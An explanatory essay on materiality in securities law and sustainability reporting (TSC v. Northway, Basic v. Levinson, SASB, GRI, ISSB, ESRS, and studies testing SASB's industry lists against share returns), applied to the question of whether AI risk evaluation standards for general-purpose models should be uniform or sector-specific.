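# General-purpose versus deployment-specific materiality in AI risk evaluation standards

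## What materiality means and what an AI evaluation standard decides

Materiality is a concept from securities law and accounting. Information is material when omitting or misstating it could change the decision of its intended reader. Companies have long used the concept to decide what belongs in an annual report. Sustainability standard-setters later applied it to issues such as pollution and working conditions, and it now appears in proposals on artificial intelligence. There it bears on which of a general-purpose model's many possible risks the company behind it must test for and report. A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many kinds of task and go into many products. The requirements could be the same for every use of the model or depend on the sector that uses it.

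Three organizations might use the same model in different ways. A hospital has it draft discharge notes, the summaries that patients take home and their family doctors work from. A bank has it read loan applications and advise the loan officer whether to approve them. A software company buys it as a coding tool that writes and runs programs, with access to the company's servers.

The patient needs to know how often a note omits a medicine or contains a made-up dose, and whether a doctor reads the note before it goes out. The bank's supervisor cares whether two applicants with the same finances get different answers, and whether the bank can explain a refusal. The software buyer worries about security holes in the code and about a tool that deletes files nobody asked it to touch. A government worries that the model would help any attacker break into a power grid or make a biological weapon,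 a concern that hardly affects any of these purchases.

Some of these risks may be the same risk. A model's tendency to make things up could produce an invented dose, an invented income figure and a call to a software library that does not exist. Whether to test for these as one topic or three is an example of the dispute between general-purpose and deployment-specific materiality.

### The legal test

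The usual definition of materiality goes back to a takeover case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). National Industries had bought 34% of TSC Industries and placed five nominees on TSC's board of ten. It then offered the remaining shareholders its own securities in exchange for theirs. The two companies sent out a joint proxy statement, the document shareholders read before they vote, and a shareholder, Northway, sued over what was missing from it.

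The appeals court had treated as material every fact that a reasonable shareholder "might" consider important. The Supreme Court rejected this standard as too low. A management afraid of lawsuits would disclose everything, and shareholders would face "an avalanche of trivial information". The Court instead required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important in deciding how to vote. Northway did not have to prove that the fact would have changed anyone's vote, only that it would have carried real weight in a reasonable shareholder's deliberation. The Court also described a material fact as one likely to have significantly altered the "total mix" of information available.

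The Court's decision depended largely on the "total mix" of information. The proxy statement did not mention that National's president chaired TSC's board. But it did disclose the 34% stake and the five nominees, and it identified him as National's president, so a reader could already see that National had influence. The Court declined to call the omission material as a matter of law. It added that the omission would have been material beyond argument if the statement had also left out the stake and the nominees. So whether a fact is material can vary from one report to another, depending on what else the reader has in front of them.

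Another omission in the case was an investment bank's valuation of some warrants, which were part of the payment, at about $3.50 each when the market price was $5.25. The lower value reduced the apparent premium for TSC's common shares from 22% to 2%. The companies answered that the premium was still 14% if one used the share prices from the day they had set the terms. The Court left whether this omission was material for trial, because whoever decides the facts should judge what a reasonable reader would infer.

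Most AI risks are uncertain events, and for those the later case, *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), is more useful. Basic had publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks, although its representatives had been meeting a would-be buyer on and off for two years. Shareholders who sold in the meantime felt cheated. The U.S. Supreme Court extended the 1976 test to Rule 10b-5, the general American ban on misleading statements in share trading. For uncertain events, it endorsed a lower court's approach of weighing the probability that the event will happen against its magnitude for the company if it does. A merger that ends a small company's existence is about the biggest thing that can happen to it, so talks can become material early even though most such talks come to nothing.

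The opinion contains no formula, but the rough idea is to multiply an event's probability by its size. Applied to AI, this means a very unlikely event can be material if it is bad enough, which is how a government would defend its interest in the weapons question. It also means that materiality depends on the reader, since the same remote possibility may be decisive for a government and irrelevant to a patient choosing whether to trust a discharge note.

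Basic's lawyers wanted a bright-line rule that merger talks would count as material only once the parties had agreed on price and structure. The Court refused, holding that ease of use did not justify such a rule and that any rule making a single fact always decisive must cover too much or too little. It refused again in *Matrixx v. Siracusano* (2011), where a drug maker argued that reports of side effects should count as material only if they showed a statistically significant increase in risk. Proskauer's *Supreme Court rejects bright lines materiality test* traces that ruling directly to the two earlier cases.

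A list of required topics is a bright line of this sort, and it is difficult to write. A court can judge each case on its facts because it rules afterwards, with evidence about one company, while a standard-setter has to write the list beforehand for companies it has never examined. *Material ESG Alpha* recounts that the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB), which wrote a separate list of topics for each industry, nevertheless took its notion of materiality from the 1976 ruling.

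### Material to whom

The shareholder in the 1976 case was a convenient reader, with one vote to cast and money at stake. Financial materiality is defined for similar readers, investors and lenders, and depends on how information bears on a company's prospects. IFRS S1, the general standard of the International Sustainability Standards Board, uses this approach. According to the summary in IAS Plus' *IFRS S1*, information is material if omitting, misstating or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the primary users of financial reports. This wording is arguably a little looser than the Supreme Court's "substantial likelihood", but the idea is the same.

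The impact materiality of information depends on the company's effects on people, society and the environment, whether or not those effects appear in its accounts. Under double materiality, a topic counts if it is material in either the financial or the impact sense. The European Union's sustainability reporting rules follow this approach, and *ESRS 1* (2026) explains how. It comes from EFRAG, the association that advises the European Commission on reporting standards. The revised version appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 21 September 2026, according to Forvis Mazars' *Navigating the revised ESRS*.

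A problem at the bank can be material in one sense but not the other. Suppose its model wrongly turns down a few hundred applicants a year, mostly people who arrived in the country too recently to have a credit history. The lost interest is negligible for a bank with millions of customers, and an investor deciding whether to buy its bonds can ignore it. But some of the applicants lose the purchase of a home, or borrow elsewhere at three times the rate. The problem is then material for its impact but not financially. The European rules allow an impact to be material on that basis alone. Under the same rules, the refusals could also become financially material a year later if they led to a large fine or a scandal.

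A difference in vocabulary causes some confusion at this point. People who work on AI safety generally use "risk" for harm to anyone. Reporting standards tend to keep the word for threats to the company and to call harm to others an "impact". Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft from a nonprofit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups, follows the accountants. It defines risks by their effect on cash flows, access to finance or cost of capital, and lists effects on people, society and the environment separately as impacts. A company that reported only its "AI risks" in that sense could leave out the refused applicants without breaking any rule of language. (Singapore's financial regulator uses "materiality" in yet another way, to grade a bank's uses of AI by how much risk they carry.)

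A single report cannot fully serve several kinds of reader. Under the European standard, companies should consider what groups of users need, but their reports are not meant to meet every individual's needs. This approach is workable for investors, trade unions and campaigners reading about one company, but harder to apply when a patient in one country, a bank supervisor in another and a defence ministry all have an interest in one model.

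### The model, the deployment and the two kinds of standard

The model is the trained network, which is identical in all three uses. The system is the model together with what a developer builds around it. For the hospital, that might be standing instructions on how to lay out a note, a connection to the patient record, and a filter that flags doses outside the normal range. The deployment is the system in use by particular people in particular conditions, such as doctors on a ward with thirty notes to sign before the shift ends. The error rate can change at each level. The dose filter catches some of the model's mistakes, and a tired doctor who signs without reading lets others through.

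The provider is the company that develops the model and places it on the market. The deployer is the organisation that uses the model, or a product built on it, so the hospital, the bank and the software company are all deployers. Often another firm buys access to the model and sells the hospital a finished note-drafting product. That firm is also a deployer, although to the hospital it looks like a supplier. Each party holds different evidence. The provider has the training data and the weights (the numbers that make up the network), while the hospital has the patients and the complaints. A company can also be both provider and deployer, as when it uses its own model to write its software.

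According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a safety evaluation tests either a model's outputs alone or how the model affects the people using it, such as whether they finish a task faster with it. The results are indirect evidence of the danger, since evaluators don't carry out a biological attack to test whether a model helps with one.

An evaluation standard specifies what someone must test and how, while a reporting standard specifies what they must disclose, to whom and in what form. Partnership on AI similarly separates managing risk from disclosing it, and its recommendations concern disclosure. They cover how the board oversees AI, who is responsible for each area of risk, and what percentage of revenue comes from high-risk applications. A company could disclose all of this without testing a model.

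Materiality was developed for reporting, and it does not apply to testing unchanged. In both court cases the company already knew the fact. National knew who chaired the board, and Basic knew whom it had been meeting. With AI, someone often has to establish the fact first. Nobody knows how often the discharge notes omit a medicine until someone compares a large batch of notes with the patient records. A reporting standard decides only who sees the results, but an evaluation standard decides which results will exist, so its writers have to guess what readers will care about before there are any results to show them.

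### One list, a list for each sector, or both

One of the two pure positions in this dispute is the uniform view, under which every general-purpose model faces the same tests and the same form of report, however it is later used. The provider would test the model for problems such as invented facts, bias, and help with cyberattacks and weapons, and would give the same report to the hospital, the bank and the software company.

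On the sector-specific view, what counts as material depends on how the AI is used. Health authorities write the list of questions for clinical notes and bank supervisors write the one for lending, each based on the decisions that people in that sector have to make. The weapons question gets an answer only if it is on some sector's list.

A layered standard is a middle position, with a common core of requirements for every model and modules that each apply to only one sector or class of use. The hospital would get the same core results as a bank, plus the results of a test for omitted medicines. Layering leaves open questions such as how long the core should be, who runs the tests in a module, and what happens to a use that no module covers. Testing and reporting can also follow different patterns. For example, a regulator could require the same tests for every model but have each deployer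 report the results in its own sector's terms.

The choice affects cost, because someone has to design and run a test for every topic on the list and repeat it when the model changes. Tests that observe real doctors at work also need doctors to take part. A topic missing from the list tends to go untested, so neither the provider nor anyone else has a result to disclose, and readers may easily take the lack of a result as good news.

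A list that is too long also does damage, because long reports bury important information. The Supreme Court feared that liability would drive companies to over-disclose. According to the explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2772* (2026), the act that revised the EU's sustainability standards, the outside firms that check the reports may also inadvertently push companies to include information nobody needs. EFRAG had proposed that companies be "not required to" report immaterial information. The Commission changed this to "shall not", with limited exceptions.

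Estimates for the same revision give some idea of the money involved, though they concern sustainability reports, not AI tests. EFRAG's draft cut the mandatory datapoints by 61%. According to the European Commission's summary of EFRAG's cost-benefit analysis, the draft would save the companies in scope an average of 34% of their reporting costs over five years. Including savings along their supply chains, the total would be about €4.7 billion for 2027 to 2031. These estimates are based on EFRAG's draft, not the text the Commission adopted. EFRAG found little overall effect on the people who read the reports, but it assessed the benefits to them mainly qualitatively because those benefits are hard to quantify.

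## How sustainability standard-setters chose material topics by industry

Many large companies published sustainability reports in the early 2010s, but few rules governed what went into them. In a 2012 article, *The Need for Sector-Specific Materiality and Sustainability Reporting Standards*, Robert Eccles, Michael Krzus, Jean Rogers and George Serafeim argued that companies would report much better if standards specified which issues are material in each sector and which indicators to use for them.

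The argument for sector-specific lists is that what is material depends on the company, so no single short list can suit everyone. If each company chooses its own topics, readers cannot compare the results, and a company can leave out topics that would embarrass it. A universal list would allow comparison, but it would have to cover both mine safety and patient privacy, and most of it would be irrelevant to any given company. Companies in the same sector use similar resources and face similar regulators, so a sector list can be short and still let investors compare competitors, which is the comparison they most want.

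Choosing material topics by industry assumes that companies in the same industry are similar in the ways that matter. That is plausible for airlines, which all burn jet fuel, but much less so for a conglomerate.

A related proposal, *Integrated Reporting and KPI*, set out a six-step process for finding each sector's indicators. The aim was to let analysts judge a company against the difficulties its sector faces, so that a cement maker, for example, would not look bad for problems that all cement makers share. The proposal did not address who would have the authority to make such reporting compulsory, which standard-setters were still debating in 2026.

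### How SASB built its lists

By then, Rogers had founded the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB) to do this work. SASB started in 2011 and adopted a conceptual framework in 2013, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SASB’s Proposed Revisions to Its Conceptual Framework and Rules of Procedure* (2020). Its staff wrote provisional standards for 77 industries, and an independent nine-member board took over the standard-setting in 2017. SASB published the finished standards in 2018, after what the IFRS Foundation's *SASB history* describes as six years of research. The IFRS Foundation, the parent body of the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), has been responsible for the standards since August 2022.

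SASB's method begins by sorting companies into industries. Most classification systems group companies by source of revenue, but companies that sell into the same market don't always share sustainability problems. SASB therefore built its own system, which groups companies by business model, resource use, effects on society and the environment, and potential for sustainability innovation, according to the IFRS Foundation's *Understanding the SASB® Standards*. The system has 77 industries in 11 sectors. The sectors range from five industries in Resource Transformation to nine in Transportation, according to the website of CGMA, a professional designation for management accountants.

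SASB's lookup tool assigns each listed company one primary industry based on its own business, regardless of what its customers do. The hospital, the bank and the software company that use the same AI model would fall into three different industries. The company that made the model would probably be in the same industry as the software company.

Next comes a common vocabulary. SASB has 26 general issue categories, which apply to no industry in particular, under five headings: environment, social capital, human capital, business model and innovation, and leadership and governance. The IFRS Foundation's *Materiality Finder* defines each one, often by stating what it leaves out. Customer Privacy, for example, covers a company's own use of personal data for other purposes, such as marketing. A hacker stealing the same data falls under Data Security. (None of the 26 categories is about AI.)

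SASB's 26 categories and 77 industries form 2,002 possible combinations. Its standards contain six topics per industry on average, or about 460 in all. Even if every topic fell under a different combination, SASB would have left out roughly three-quarters of the combinations.

SASB included a topic only if there was evidence that it affects companies' finances and evidence that investors are interested in it, according to an interview in IR Impact's *Developing the SASB framework*. In Financial Advisor's *What's Next for Standard Setting at SASB*, Rogers said SASB also consulted nearly 3,000 experts through its industry working groups.

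The investor-interest test excludes topics that nobody would read about, but it also favours problems that investors have already noticed. A new hazard has produced few losses, and investors may not be asking about it yet, partly because no company reports on it. Rights CoLab, a human rights organisation, pressed SASB on this when SASB was revising its framework. SASB had distinguished information that matters for sustainable development from information that also matters for a company's value. Rights CoLab asked how a risk moves from the first group to the second, and how SASB would recognise a risk that was still "pre-financial". This is a serious weakness for a fast-changing technology, because the evidence for listing a topic may appear only after the damage has occurred.

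Each topic chosen for an industry needs metrics. There are 13 per industry on average and about 1,000 in total, and a technical protocol defines how to calculate each one. The standards also contain activity metrics, which measure the size of the operation. A group with 40 hospitals will have more accidents than a group with two, so a reader needs the number of beds or admissions to interpret the difference.

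### One category in two industries

The Product Quality & Safety category, for example, concerns unintended characteristics of a product or service that may endanger its users, and includes recalls and product testing. The *Materiality Finder* compares how this category and two neighbouring categories are treated in health care delivery and soft drinks.

| General issue category | Non-Alcoholic Beverages | Health Care Delivery |
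|---|---|---|
| Product Quality & Safety | no topic | Quality of Care & Patient Satisfaction |
| Customer Welfare | Health & Nutrition | Management of Controlled Substances |
| Selling Practices & Product Labeling | Product Labeling & Marketing | Pricing & Billing Transparency |

In health care, the general category of product safety becomes a topic about treatment. The industry's 2018 standard had hospitals report, among other things, their number of serious reportable events, such as surgery on the wrong part of the body. No other industry could use that metric, and a hospital would learn little from a general instruction to report on product safety.

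The soft drinks standard has no topic under Product Quality & Safety, the category for product malfunctions. Drinks makers do have safety problems, and a contaminated batch would fit the definition, but the evidence for the typical drinks company presumably fell short on one of SASB's two tests. Sugar, the industry's better-known health problem, falls under the next category, Customer Welfare, which covers harm from products that work as designed.

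An empty cell therefore reflects SASB's judgement about the typical company at the time of its review, and doesn't mean the risk is small. The drinks industry's standard wouldn't prompt a company that has had two recalls to discuss them, although the company could add the topic itself.

SASB always allowed companies to depart from the list of topics for their industry. The guide to the standards describes each list as neither a "floor" nor a "ceiling". A chemicals company that sells nothing to farmers can ignore the topic on genetically modified organisms, and a power company that buys all its electricity has less use for the metrics on direct emissions. The IFRS Foundation's *FAQs* add that a company can report on a SASB topic while stating that it has not concluded the information is material. The lists are therefore best understood as predictions of what will be material for a typical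 company, and each company then checks them against its own circumstances. Researchers have tested the accuracy of these predictions against share returns.

Sorting companies by industry works badly for those that span several. A finance executive at Unilever, which sells ice cream, tea, deodorant and soap, told the IFRS Foundation that the company did not "fit neatly" anywhere. Kinder Morgan, an American pipeline operator, compiled the metrics from five or six standards, found the list overwhelming at first, and then shortened it by looking for overlaps. For companies with very unusual business models, including those built on emerging technology, the guide suggests assembling a custom template from several industries' topics. The provider of a general-purpose model is an extreme example of a company that spans industries, because its product could be used in most of the 77.

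SASB's 77 industry lists also share a good deal of content under different industry headings. Energy management appears in 35 industries, employee health and safety in 26 and water management in 25, and in most of them the metrics are identical or nearly so. The UK Sustainability Disclosure Technical Advisory Committee, which advises the British government on whether to adopt the ISSB's standards, reported in its *Letter to ISSB Chair* (2026) that four energy topics with different names, such as "Energy Management in Retail" and "Energy Management in Manufacturing", had the same metrics and protocols.

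### Other ways of dividing the work

In its 2021 rules, the Global Reporting Initiative (GRI), whose standards are widely used, defines a company's material topics as those that represent its most significant impacts on the economy, the environment and people, including their human rights. Its standards come in three series. The universal standards apply to every company and explain how to identify material topics. The topic standards contain the disclosures for individual subjects such as waste or child labour, and a company uses only those that match its material topics. Each sector standard lists the topics likely to be material in one line of business.

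GRI planned about 40 sector standards and began with the sectors where it thought the harm was greatest. Between 2021 and 2024 it published standards for oil and gas, for coal, for agriculture, aquaculture and fishing, and for mining. A company that reports in accordance with the GRI standards has to go through every topic in its sector's standard, list any it decides are not material, and explain why. This is stricter than SASB, which only recommends that a company explain why it omits or modifies a metric. It also lets a reader see whether the company considered a topic and dropped it or never thought about it.

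Choosing sectors by their impact on other people, rather than on investors, changes which sectors come first. GRI could prioritize coal without having to show that investors in coal companies would lose money.

The ISSB combines general disclosure requirements with lists of topics for each industry. IFRS S1 requires a company to report the sustainability-related risks and opportunities that could reasonably be expected to affect its prospects, and how it governs and manages them. It doesn't name those risks, and the *FAQs* compare it to an outline. To identify them, companies must "refer to and consider" the SASB Standards. A company can conclude that a topic on its industry's list does not apply to it, but only after considering it. Climate is the only topic with its own standard, IFRS S2.

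Standard-setters have covered greenhouse gas emissions both in industry lists and in a core standard for all industries. SASB listed direct emissions (Scope 1) in only 22 industries, where it thought regulation or changing demand would most likely affect companies' accounts. IFRS S2 requires companies in every industry to disclose their direct emissions, emissions from the energy they buy (Scope 2) and emissions from the rest of their value chain (Scope 3), if the information is material. The IFRS Foundation says the two approaches are different but not in conflict.

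That is logically correct, since a rule for every industry also covers the 22, but the combination has confused people. According to the IFRS Foundation's *Feedback summary* (2026), a few respondents to an ISSB consultation worried that the emphasis on Scope 1 in the SASB Standards could imply that no other emissions are material in those industries. A few others wanted emissions removed from the SASB Standards because IFRS S2 already covers them. Richard Barker, an ISSB member, objected that the draft for meat, poultry and dairy lacked important disclosures on Scope 3, which for that industry includes emissions from the farms that supply it. In any layered standard, when a sector module repeats part of the common core, readers may assume that only the repeated part counts.

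The European Union adopted a broad core of standards for companies in all sectors. These European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS) cover climate, pollution, workers, affected communities and several other subjects, and they apply double materiality. Sector standards were to follow, and EFRAG had started work on those for oil and gas and for mining. The 2022 directive behind the system justified sector standards much as Eccles and his co-authors had, on the grounds that companies in the same sector often face similar risks and have similar impacts, and that comparisons between them are especially valuable to users.

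### The argument over the status of the SASB Standards

In July 2025 the ISSB proposed the first large revision of the SASB Standards since it took them over. The proposal included a full review of nine industries (all eight in the Extractives & Minerals Processing sector, plus processed foods) and changes to align some metrics in 41 others on shared topics such as water management and workforce health and safety. In March 2026 the ISSB added three industries (agricultural products; meat, poultry and dairy; and electric utilities), which completed its list of 12 priorities (IFRS Foundation, 2026). The ISSB aimed to align the language with IFRS S1, make the standards work better outside the United States, and make them fit with other systems, including GRI's.

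Almost all respondents to the 2025 consultation agreed with the objective, and most stressed that risks related to nature and workers vary by industry. Oil and gas companies, however, complained that the metrics were too prescriptive and added to the burden of the ISSB's own standards. These companies had an interest in the outcome, since their industries were among those under review. Some companies and investors in North America feared that aligning with GRI and the ESRS would bring in disclosures that investors don't need, but they generally gave no specific examples.

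A few national standard-setters and accounting firms raised a more basic question about the current status of the SASB Standards. Under IFRS S1, a company "shall" refer to the standards and consider whether they apply. Some British companies read this as close to an order to report everything on the list, and worried about how their auditors would interpret it. The technical protocols for the metrics also use "shall" often, but there it governs how to calculate a figure once a company has decided to report it. A hurried reader could easily mistake this for a duty to report.

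The UK government responded by changing "shall" to "may" in its own version of IFRS S1. Most respondents to its consultation supported the change. The change makes clear that the SASB Standards are guidance in the UK, but a British company no longer has to consult its industry's list, so investors can no longer be sure that it considered the usual topics.

The confusion over materiality predates the ISSB. In October 2021, SASB staff told their board about "pervasive and ongoing market confusion" over the term, according to the IFRS Foundation's *Conceptual Framework*. Some of this confusion seems to come from the method itself. An industry list identifies topics likely to be material for a typical company, but the legal test is whether a topic is material for the particular company reporting. Companies see a topic on an official list and conclude that it must be material for them. The UK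 committee made this point in its letter of July 2026, and had earlier asked the ISSB to discourage companies from disclosing listed information that is immaterial in their case.

The *FAQs*, in a passage from around the time IFRS S1 came out, say that the ISSB intends to make the industry metrics mandatory, subject to consultation. The UK committee wants them to remain mainly guidance, and it asked the ISSB to say plainly if it meant to turn them into standards later.

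The committee urged the ISSB to pause the industry-by-industry review and restructure the whole set into general disclosures for every company, topic metrics that work the same way in any industry, and metrics that make sense in only one industry. On water, for example, a company would describe in general terms how it manages the risk. It would also report total water withdrawn and consumed, using a metric common to all industries where water matters. An oil and gas producer would also report the share of its fractured wells for which the fracturing chemicals are public, and only this metric would stay in an industry standard. Because so many SASB metrics are already shared across industries, this would make the industry lists much shorter without removing any industry-specific metrics.

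The committee also suggested letting companies work out their own industry disclosures first and standardising them once practice has converged. In its letter, it did not dwell on the drawback that, until then, investors would be left with the kind of reports that Eccles and his co-authors criticised in 2012.

Some of the committee's criticisms concern boundaries that would remain under any restructuring. One involves a food company that supplies smallholders with seed, chooses the crop variety and planting dates, and buys the entire harvest, but neither employs the farmers nor owns the land. The draft for agricultural products has separate metrics for direct farming and for buying from others, but it doesn't define direct farming. How the company's arrangement is classified determines which metrics apply and whether emissions from the fields count as its own. Much the same question of responsibility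 would arise for a software firm that builds a hospital product on someone else's model.

There is little evidence from the investors and lenders who read these disclosures. The committee tried to involve a wide range of them in its response, but only one investor took part. That investor supported industry-specific disclosure but had no detailed views on the proposed amendments. The committee concluded that it was hard to tell how useful the metrics are for decisions. More investors responded to the ISSB's own consultation, and they were mostly favourable, but people who already use the SASB Standards are the most likely to respond to a consultation about them.

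The ISSB took three tentative decisions on 29 October 2026 (IFRS Foundation, 2026). All ten members agreed to explain in the SASB Standards that the requirements of IFRS S1 apply when a company uses the SASB Standards to report under the ISSB's standards. Nine agreed to extend two exemptions in IFRS S1 to these companies, allowing them to withhold information that the law forbids them to disclose and, under certain conditions, commercially sensitive information about an opportunity. Nine also agreed that these companies can rely on reasonable information available to them without undue cost or effort.

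These decisions partly match the UK committee's position. In particular, a topic's presence on an industry list will not override the materiality test in IFRS S1. The committee had also recommended adding the word "guidance" to the standards' title, and the members discussed renaming them but were not asked to decide. There is little sign of a pause, as the ISSB's staff had recommended in July 2026 that the next phase be a comprehensive revision of the six standards in the Technology & Communications sector.

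### The European Union drops its sector standards

The EU has dropped the obligation to adopt sector-specific standards. The European Commission proposed this change on 26 February 2025 as part of a package of simplifications known as the Omnibus, according to the CSSF's *Omnibus package*, a summary by Luxembourg's financial regulator. The Commission argued that sector standards would have increased the number of datapoints that companies must report. The resulting directive came into force on 18 March 2026.

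That reason is sound if sector standards are added to a long set of core standards, as the EU had planned. The first ESRS were already very detailed, and companies had complained loudly about the cost. The reason is weaker as an argument against sector standards in general. SASB's lists average 13 metrics, and a list that short can save a company work by identifying which topics to examine. The EU could have shortened the core standards and kept short sector lists, but it dropped the sector standards as well.

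The revised ESRS, which the Commission adopted on 3 July 2026, have a much smaller core. They have over 60% fewer mandatory datapoints than the first version, much as EFRAG had proposed, and over 70% fewer in total, according to XBRL International's *Europe adopts slimmed-down ESRS and voluntary standard* (2026). The total fell further because the Commission deleted all the optional datapoints. The standards entered into force on 10 November 2026 and apply to financial years from 2027, as XBRL International's *Revised ESRS become law* reported, though companies may use them a year early.

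The revision also changed who decides what is material. A company may now assess materiality from the top down, starting from its business as a whole, without scoring every individual impact, risk and opportunity. The European Commission specified, for example, that a company's management should decide which pollutants are material, taking into account its activities and sector. Under a sector standard for chemicals, the standard-setter would have made that decision once for the whole industry. Now each chemicals company makes it separately, so two competitors with similar plants may report on different substances.

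Companies that want an industry list can still use another standard-setter's. The revised ESRS name the ISSB's standards (including SASB's) and GRI's as sources of guidance for company-specific information. SASB wrote its lists for investors and GRI starts from impact, so a European company that has to cover financial and impact materiality may well need to consult both.

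## Did the industry lists pick out what matters?

Researchers test the predictions in SASB's lists against past ratings of companies on many sustainability topics. They use each industry's list to sort the topics into material and immaterial, then check which group of ratings better predicts an outcome that readers care about. The unlisted topics must be included because well-run companies may do well on every topic and also make more money. If ratings on the unlisted topics predict the outcome just as well, the list hasn't helped to predict it.

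Because SASB wrote for investors, the natural outcome to test is share returns. Researchers usually look at alpha, the part of a return that remains after they account for known patterns in share prices, which they call factors. One such pattern is that shares in small companies have tended to earn more than shares in large ones. If a portfolio returned 12% in a year when its mix of companies would normally have earned 10%, its alpha was 2%. To estimate alpha, researchers fit an equation to many months of returns:

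portfolio return − risk-free return = α + β₁F₁ + β₂F₂ + … + error

Each F is the return on one factor that month, and each β is how strongly the portfolio moves with that factor. Alpha is the constant that remains. If a researcher leaves out a factor that affects the portfolio, that factor's effect can show up as alpha.

### The original test

*Corporate Sustainability* (Khan, Serafeim and Yoon, 2016) was the first paper to test SASB's lists this way. It used ratings from MSCI KLD, a database that records which of many strengths and concerns a company has, such as a good waste policy or a poor safety record. The sample covered 2,396 American companies, with 14,388 company-years of usable data, in the 45 industries for which SASB had produced lists by February 2014.

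Three researchers matched the ratings to the lists by hand. One decided which of KLD's 124 items corresponded to a topic on each industry's list, a second repeated the work, and a third settled their differences, which affected 2% of the decisions. The number of material items ranged from 13 in health care to 32 in services, and all other items counted as immaterial.

For each company and year, Khan and colleagues subtracted concerns from strengths to get one score for the listed topics and another for the unlisted ones. A company with two strengths and three concerns on listed topics would score −1. They took the change in each score since the previous year and removed the part explained by the company's sector and by changes in its size, profitability, debt and a few other characteristics. At the end of each March they ranked companies on what remained, formed portfolios from the top and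 bottom of the ranking, and held them for a year. The five factors in their equation for portfolio returns were the market as a whole, company size, the ratio of book value to market value, momentum (the tendency of recent winners to keep winning) and liquidity.

The table shows the top portfolio's alpha minus the bottom portfolio's, in percent per year. An asterisk marks differences that are statistically significant at the 5% level in a one-tailed test.

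| Portfolio design | Listed topics | Unlisted topics | All topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top and bottom fifths, weighted by company value | 4.18* | 3.37* | 2.93* |
| Top and bottom tenths, weighted by company value | 7.47* | 2.72 | 2.29 |
| Top and bottom fifths, equal weights | 2.69* | −0.49 | −0.22 |
| Top and bottom tenths, equal weights | 2.75* | −2.73* | 0.11 |

The companies that had improved most on listed topics did better in all four designs, while results for unlisted topics were mixed. Khan and colleagues suggested that investors had been slow to react to the ratings because nobody had yet told them which ratings were material. Return on sales also grew more over the next two to five years at the companies that had improved most on listed topics, while improvement on unlisted topics made no clear difference.

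These are good results for SASB, but less solid than the article's abstract suggests. In the first row, the unlisted topics also predicted returns, almost as well as the listed ones. The two equal-weighted results for listed topics would not be significant at the 5% level in the more usual two-tailed test. When Khan and colleagues used the whole range of scores instead of singling out the top fifth, the link to returns was weak or insignificant, partly because companies in the middle of the ranking did worse than those at the bottom.

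A more direct comparison supports the list. Companies that had improved on listed topics but not on unlisted ones had an alpha of 4.83% a year, compared with −0.38% for companies with the opposite pattern. But each portfolio held only about 35 companies, and the article warns against relying on them too heavily.

The estimates also changed between drafts. In Khan and colleagues' 2015 working paper, the value-weighted difference for fifths on unlisted topics was 0.71% and insignificant, but in the accepted version it was 3.37% and significant. The changes to the data and method don't look dramatic. The sample grew by about 7%, the number of KLD items rose from 109 to 124, and the calculation gained three control variables.

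Hindsight is another problem. The returns run from April 1993 to March 2014, but SASB started issuing standards only in 2013. Its staff chose topics partly on evidence of financial effects, so they knew something about how those years had turned out. Khan and colleagues answered a related worry, that success was guaranteed, by arguing that lobbying by campaigners or companies could have produced a useless list and that the test could have exposed it. That is a fair point, but hindsight could still explain some of the list's success.

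### Hundreds of other models

Any test like this involves dozens of choices that reasonable people could make differently. In *Corporate Sustainability: A Model Uncertainty Analysis of Materiality*, Berchicci and King (2021) examined how much these choices mattered. They varied how SASB's topics map to KLD's items, how companies map to SASB's sectors, what counts as a material signal, which companies to include and which statistical model to use. This gave them close to 450 models.

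Researchers reproduced the original estimate, but the positive link between material scores and later returns did not hold consistently across the other models. They concluded that the estimate was a statistical artefact. The American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper* more mildly describes the link as weaker and more complicated than people had thought.

The main objection to this method is that the choice of the 450 models depends heavily on Berchicci and King's own judgement. *Material ESG Alpha* raises this objection, although it too is critical of the original result. If many of the models sort topics badly, counting them equally with the good ones will dilute a real effect. But an investor who wants to use the lists has to make the same choices without knowing which are right, so a result that depends on one particular set of choices is of little use to them.

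In *Building knowledge by mapping model uncertainty in six studies* (2022), Berchicci and King had applied similar methods to six studies from an older literature on social and financial performance, whose findings had seemed to conflict. All six were consistent with a simple pattern in which companies that do well socially also tend to do well financially, but improvements in social performance seldom come before financial gains. This casts some doubt on the idea that a rising rating predicts higher returns, although the six studies did not use SASB's lists.

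### The missing factors

In *Material ESG Alpha*, published in 2024 in the same journal as the original article, Byung Hyun Ahn, Panos Patatoukas and George Skiadopoulos accepted the result and looked for another explanation. Using ratings of the 500 largest American companies from 1991 to 2016, they formed a portfolio of companies whose score on listed topics had just risen. Measured against the original five factors, the portfolio had an alpha of 0.22% a month, or about 2.7% a year.

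Adding factors for profitability and asset growth to the equation reduced alpha to about 1 basis point a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Shares in profitable companies have tended to earn more than shares in unprofitable ones, as have shares in companies with slow asset growth compared with those in fast-growing companies.

Ahn and colleagues argue that large, profitable, slow-growing companies have money to spend on safety programmes and on staff who answer rating agencies' questionnaires. Such companies improved their material score in 17.7% of years, against 10.7% for small, unprofitable, fast-growing ones. An investor who bought companies with rising scores was therefore also buying established companies, whose shares would have been expected to do well anyway. When Ahn and colleagues picked companies on size, profitability and growth alone, they got a portfolio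 with about the same returns and about the same overall sustainability score.

The result held in 60 combinations of companies and periods, including the original article's years and sectors. It also held for a family of share indices that Bloomberg launched in 2019, which use SASB's lists and combine ratings from four other providers. This is a useful check, since rating agencies often disagree about the same company. The index returns run from April 2014 to October 2021, after SASB's first lists came out, so there is less room for hindsight. (The returns before the launch are a reconstruction.)

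Some of the original ranking may also have been noise. In the full KLD database, only 18.8% of material scores rose or fell from one year to the next. A top fifth would therefore have to include companies whose scores had not changed, and the adjustment for size, debt and other characteristics would determine which ones. Ahn and colleagues still found an alpha of about 25 basis points a month when they ranked companies in the original way, but it too disappeared once they added the two factors.

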